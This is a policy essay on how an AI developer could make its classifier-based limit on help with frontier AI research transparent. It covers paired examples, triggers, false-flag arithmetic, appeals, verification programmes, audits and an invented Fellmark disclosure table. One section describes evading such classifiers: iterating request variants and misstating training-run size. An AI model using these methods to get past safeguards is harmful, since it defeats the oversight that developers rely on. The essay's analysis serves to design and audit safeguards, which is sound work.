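A published scope needs examples of both restricted and allowed requests. Anthropic gives both for distillation. It blocks a request to repeat Claude's reasoning word for word but allows "why did you do that?" For frontier LLM development, it gives only restricted examples and says most other work should be unaffected. On its help page for the Fable models, Anthropic calls these tasks a "narrow set" but describes its blocking safeguards as a whole as "intentionally broad". Pairs of similar tasks, one restricted and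 one allowed, would be more helpful. For example, a developer might restrict software that spreads pretraining over 5,000 chips and permit software that spreads fine-tuning over eight.

The developer should also name the harm it fears and the measurement that triggers the limit. In its August post on biology, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex tasks and give a malicious user significant help, and it cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. This gives readers a specific argument to assess. For AI research, Anthropic has named a general worry about speeding up other developers, but no measurement that would start or end the limit.

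Refusing to help a rival slows it only to the extent that the restricted model is better than the best alternative, so the size of that lead could trigger the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on the second version of FrontierSWE, a test of large engineering problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5 percent. If Anthropic had set the trigger at a ten-point lead over the best model from another company, Fable 5.2's 4.4-point lead would not have met it. A real trigger would need a test of the restricted tasks themselves, with the safeguards off.

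If every developer could lift its limit because a competitor offered the same help, nobody would restrict anything. A trigger based on competitors' offers suits a company acting alone, which can't withhold what customers can buy elsewhere. A limit shared by all developers would need a trigger based on the danger itself.

### Why the limit can catch safety research

Much safety research uses the same code as frontier development. An interpretability researcher records a model's internal signals as it runs, and often trains a second network to sort them into recognisable concepts. That takes a data pipeline and a training run on several chips. Evaluators sometimes train a deliberate flaw into a model to see whether their tests find it, and they run thousands of long tasks at once. The code that splits a model across eight chips looks the same in these projects as in a small experiment at a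 frontier laboratory.

In June, researchers in interpretability, safety pretraining and safety post-training worried that they could not tell whether the original safeguard would affect them. Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, was among those who hesitated to use Fable 5. After Anthropic made the limit visible, one user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The user thought the work was good and would not have noticed the switch without being told. These anecdotes show that the fear was reasonable, but an error rate can't be calculated from them, and Anthropic's help pages don't give one for safety researchers.

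Anthropic's work on biology shows how a developer could narrow the scope. The company rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. That is a large improvement for users, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks were mistakes. Safety researchers could similarly help write the rules for AI research.

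An exemption for anyone who claims to be doing safety research would be too easy to abuse. The scale of the work is a better guide. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For a model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, that is

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

The federal law that Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* sets a threshold about 80,000 times as high. If a university group trains nothing near that size, Anthropic has little reason to treat it as a frontier developer. But frontier laboratories also test ideas on small models, so an exemption based only on run size would cover much of their research too. A developer restricting help would have to check who is asking as well as how large the run is.

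### Why most flags can be wrong

If restricted requests are rare enough, even an accurate classifier will be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose customers send a million requests and 100 of them are restricted. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those flags 90. If it also wrongly flags 0.04 percent of the other 999,900, that adds about 400. Only 90 of the roughly 490 flagged requests, or 18 percent, are restricted.

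| Truly restricted, per million | Share of other requests wrongly flagged | Total flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | about 490 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 190 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.001% | about 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | about 1,300 | 69% |

Anthropic originally estimated that its safeguard would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. This figure does not measure the safeguard's accuracy, because all 300 requests could have been restricted work, or 90 could have been restricted and the other 210 harmless.

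An average error rate also doesn't show which customers are wrongly flagged. Suppose that 300 of the 400 wrong flags in the first row fall on researchers who train small models, and that those researchers send 3,000 of the million requests. The classifier would then wrongly flag 10 percent of their requests, while the overall rate stayed at 0.04 percent. The developer should therefore publish error rates for each type of customer.

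Two of the necessary figures are easy to measure: the share of flags that are correct and the share of restricted requests that the classifier catches. Reviewers can estimate the first by judging a random sample of flags. With 200 flags and a true share of 18 percent, the estimate would usually be within about five percentage points. Finding the restricted requests that the classifier missed is much harder. The example has only ten among almost a million unflagged requests, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to find one. They can instead plant restricted requests of their own. If the classifier catches 270 of 300, its catch rate on requests of that kind is 90 percent, give or take about three points. This works only if the planted requests resemble those that real customers send, including customers who disguise their purpose.

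A restriction can be reasonable even if only 18 percent of its flags are correct. Anthropic knowingly accepted many wrong flags in biology because one missed request might contribute to a catastrophe. For AI research, the balance depends largely on how good the weaker fallback model is. If it is nearly as good as the restricted model, a wrong flag does little harm to a university, but a correct flag also does very little to delay a careless developer. The company imposing the restriction can't defend it by claiming both that the fallback is almost as good and that withholding the better model makes an important difference.

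### Appeals

In the June statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic told users of its apps to report mistakes through feedback buttons and gave API customers an appeal form. It said the reports would help it tune the classifiers. Tuning helps future users, but a researcher in the middle of a project needs a decision on their own case.

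A proper appeal would go to a person, who would answer by a published deadline and could lift the limit for the whole project. Users should also get back any money a mistaken block cost them, since Anthropic charges for some of the requests it blocks in this category.

If each appeal covered a single request, reviewing the 400 wrong flags in the example at ten minutes each would take 67 hours for every million requests. Checking a research group once and then trusting its later requests would take less work.

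### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic already does this for security specialists. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three levels, and applicants have to prove more to reach each higher one.

| Level | Work it permits | Who may apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Identity, a description of the work and basic account security | Two days |
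| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and tools for such tests | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Proof of competence, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report, and stricter security, including background checks | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a detailed review with the US government | None |

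An applicant that Anthropic turns down can try again after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed grounds on which the company might refuse an organisation, including work outside the programme's defensive purpose, trouble confirming the applicant's identity, and the risk that a government could compel access or that the abilities could reach someone else. The list did not include competition with Anthropic, although the company sells its own security product.

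Through the Life Sciences Verification Program, organisations that do legitimate biological research can use Anthropic's most capable models for internal work with more permissive safeguards. *Trusted access for life sciences* describes a similar scheme at OpenAI, which asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

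Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 for vetted users, only through the cybersecurity and life sciences programmes, and lists no equivalent for AI research. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes an older scheme in which the company has given safety researchers special access to Claude in select cases since 2022. That description predates the classifier, so it is not evidence that people in the scheme are exempt from the limit.

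### What a rival would have to prove

A programme for AI research could start with universities and nonprofit safety groups. They would prove their identities, describe their projects and agree to a maximum size for their training runs. A two-day wait, the target for Defense Access, seems reasonable.

A company that trains frontier models would have to show much more:

- **Ownership and security.** It would disclose who controls it, and protect its accounts and model weights at least as well as Red Team Access requires an applicant to protect its accounts.
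- **Tests for dangerous abilities.** It would have a published threshold for AI self-improvement, and an outside evaluator would have tested its latest model.
- **Control of its own AI agents.** It would monitor the agents that do its research, and report serious incidents.
- **Limits on use.** It would not train on Claude's answers, or pass its access on to anyone else.

Anthropic should not judge whether a competitor qualifies, because it would see the competitor's secrets and gain from refusing. An independent assessor could examine the evidence and tell Anthropic only whether the company had qualified. The assessor should also apply the same test to Anthropic, which would have no good reason to hold others to a standard it couldn't meet. Anthropic would also have to approve the competitor's work in writing, since its terms otherwise forbid using Claude to build competing models.

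The strongest rivals might not apply, because they would have to send details of their training systems to a competitor. The cybersecurity programme requires most members to let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic is developing a way for eligible organisations to keep this data on infrastructure they control, which might help. Even then, universities and smaller companies would probably benefit most.

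A more basic objection is that a careful rival can still move fast. Giving careful developers access makes sense if Anthropic fears carelessness. But if it fears the speed of the whole field, helping any rival makes the problem worse, however good that rival's safeguards. In that case, the limit should also apply to Anthropic's own staff.

### A published rule and the people who probe it

The more a developer explains about a limit, the easier the limit is to evade. An attacker can send many versions of a request, keep those that get through and vary them further. Britain's AI Security Institute has used an attack of this kind against Anthropic's classifiers. Visible notices make such attacks easier, as Anthropic argued in June. Publishing the limit's scope also helps attackers, since someone who knows that runs on 5,000 chips are restricted can claim to have only eight.

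A developer can publish what it restricts without revealing how it detects those requests. In its biology post, Anthropic divided requests into four groups: clearly harmful, usable for both good and harm, almost certainly harmless but blocked as a safety margin, and clearly harmless. Readers learned that Anthropic was deliberately blocking some innocent work, but not which wording would get past the classifier. A developer can keep the training examples, scores and known weaknesses secret, and can also look for repeated probing across a whole account.

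Some people will still evade the restriction, but that matters less for AI research than for biology. One dangerous answer about a pathogen might be enough to cause great harm. A company building a frontier model needs help with many problems over months, so a few answers that slip past the classifier won't save it much time. A developer can therefore use a more open rule for AI research than for biology, even if that rule is somewhat easier to evade.

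### Confidential audit

An outside auditor can check the parts of a restriction that are kept secret. Anthropic has given American and British government testers similar access before. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, detailed lists of prohibited requests and the classifiers' scores. Those testers were looking for ways past the safeguards, but an auditor of the limit on AI research could use the same kinds of material to find out whether Anthropic restricts more than it admits.

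The auditor would first compare the full internal rules with the published scope. It would then draw its own random sample of flagged requests, and two reviewers would judge each one without knowing which customer had sent it. The auditor would also plant requests to measure how many the classifier misses, and run the classifier on a sample of requests from the developer's own staff to count how many it flags. The public would get the rates, their margins of error and any disagreements, while the requests and the detection rules stayed confidential. Because customers' code is sensitive, the reviewers would have to work on the developer's systems. They could not check customers whose requests the developer doesn't keep.

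METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows the value of such access. METR saw unpublished material, and a reader with only the summary could hardly have caught the miscounted survey answer. METR also recommended larger surveys, more detailed answer options and other evidence that could give earlier warning. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR published an updated review alongside the original, each with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could therefore see what METR thought of the report it first received.

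A reviewer who depends on what a company hands over can't be sure what it has left out. METR could fall back on its own tests. An outside auditor of the classifier would need the same independence, so it should draw the samples itself. Redaction is a separate problem. Much of the best evidence in METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed was withheld from the public. The auditor and the developer could agree beforehand on which figures the developer may not redact.

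The developer should also commit to the audit before it knows the results. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic gave outsiders a nearly final version of that model to assess for several risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a company that can choose which subjects outsiders review can also exclude those that might embarrass it.

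### Internal use and an expiry date

A developer could easily disclose a great deal about internal use, because it already has the classifier. It could run the classifier on its own staff's requests without blocking any, then publish the share it flags. Outsiders would see how much restricted work the company does with the model it withholds from them.

Disclosure doesn't slow anything, so a stricter rule would add conditions. The strictest would give staff the same fallback as customers. This would apply the limit equally, but it would also take the best model away from the company's safety researchers, and the company would lose part of its lead if its rivals did nothing similar. A milder rule would let staff do restricted work only under the conditions that a rival must meet for trusted access. This follows from the company's own argument, because if its safeguards justify exempting its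 staff, it should be willing to show that they meet the same standard.

The limit should also expire after a fixed period unless the developer renews it with new evidence. Six months would be reasonable, since Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, and the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the public frontier. To renew the limit, the developer would have to publish current error rates and show that its model still offered restricted help that customers couldn't get elsewhere. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why it left the limit off Opus 5 in July and brought it back for Opus 5.5 in September. The limit could expire just as the danger was growing, but a developer that had measured the danger could easily renew it.

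### What a company can do alone

Any developer could now adopt most of these measures without anyone else's permission: notices, paired examples, a stated trigger, error rates, appeals, an expiry date and a count of internal use. Anthropic (2026) already publishes short summaries of its models' abilities and safeguards in its *Transparency Hub*, which would be a natural place to publish the results. It could also open trusted access to universities on its own, as it did for biologists.

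Giving rivals access requires an assessor that both sides trust. Developers could pay for one together, but each should decide for itself whom to serve, because a joint refusal could look like an illegal boycott. A company can also hire its own auditor, but everyone should keep in mind that it can choose a different one the next year. Only a regulator could demand a company's records and penalise it for withholding them. Anthropic's proposed federal law includes outside evaluation of large developers, and Congress could extend that evaluation to the limits developers place on customers.

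A lasting limit on internal research is the hardest part for a company to adopt alone. OpenAI paused some of its own work for weeks in 2026, so a short pause is possible. Over a longer period, a company would fall behind any competitor that carried on, so it would need a law or a lawful agreement that bound its competitors too.

### A model disclosure

The table shows how an imagined developer, Fellmark, might report on a limit for its model Fellmark 3. All the figures are invented.

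| Item | Fellmark 3, January to March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Restricted work | Software that spreads pretraining over more than 1,000 chips; design of AI chips; kernels for chips that are not on public sale |
| Similar work that is permitted | Fine-tuning on up to 64 chips; interpretability tools; evaluations; kernels for chips on public sale |
| Danger | Developers without adequate safeguards could automate AI research sooner |
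| Trigger | The model saves engineers at least 25% more time on restricted tasks than the best model available elsewhere; latest result 31% |
| What users see | The category, where the trigger was, and the name of the model that answers |
| Flagged requests | 30,000 of 200 million (0.015%) |
| Accuracy | 60% of flags correct, within 3 points, from a sample of 1,000; 270 of 300 planted requests caught |
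| Wrong flags by group | Universities and nonprofits: 6,000 of 1.2 million requests (0.5%). Everyone else: 6,000 of 198.8 million (0.003%) |
| Appeals | 900 filed, 610 upheld; typical wait two working days; charges refunded |
| Trusted access | Approved: 22 of 27 universities and nonprofits, and 6 of 14 companies, including 2 that sell competing models |
| Internal use | Staff may do restricted work under the conditions set for approved rivals; the classifier would have flagged 360,000 of their 3 million requests (12%) |
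| Outside audit | The auditor chose the samples and confirmed the figures above; it could not check customers whose requests Fellmark does not keep |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027, unless Fellmark renews the limit with new results |

A critic could learn a lot from this, but it would give an attacker little help in getting past the classifier. Fellmark's staff sent twelve times as many restricted-looking requests as all its customers combined, so the limit affects only a small part of the restricted work that people do with the model. Universities and nonprofits were more than 160 times as likely as other customers to have a harmless request flagged. Fellmark would need to add more of their work to its permitted examples before renewing the limit.
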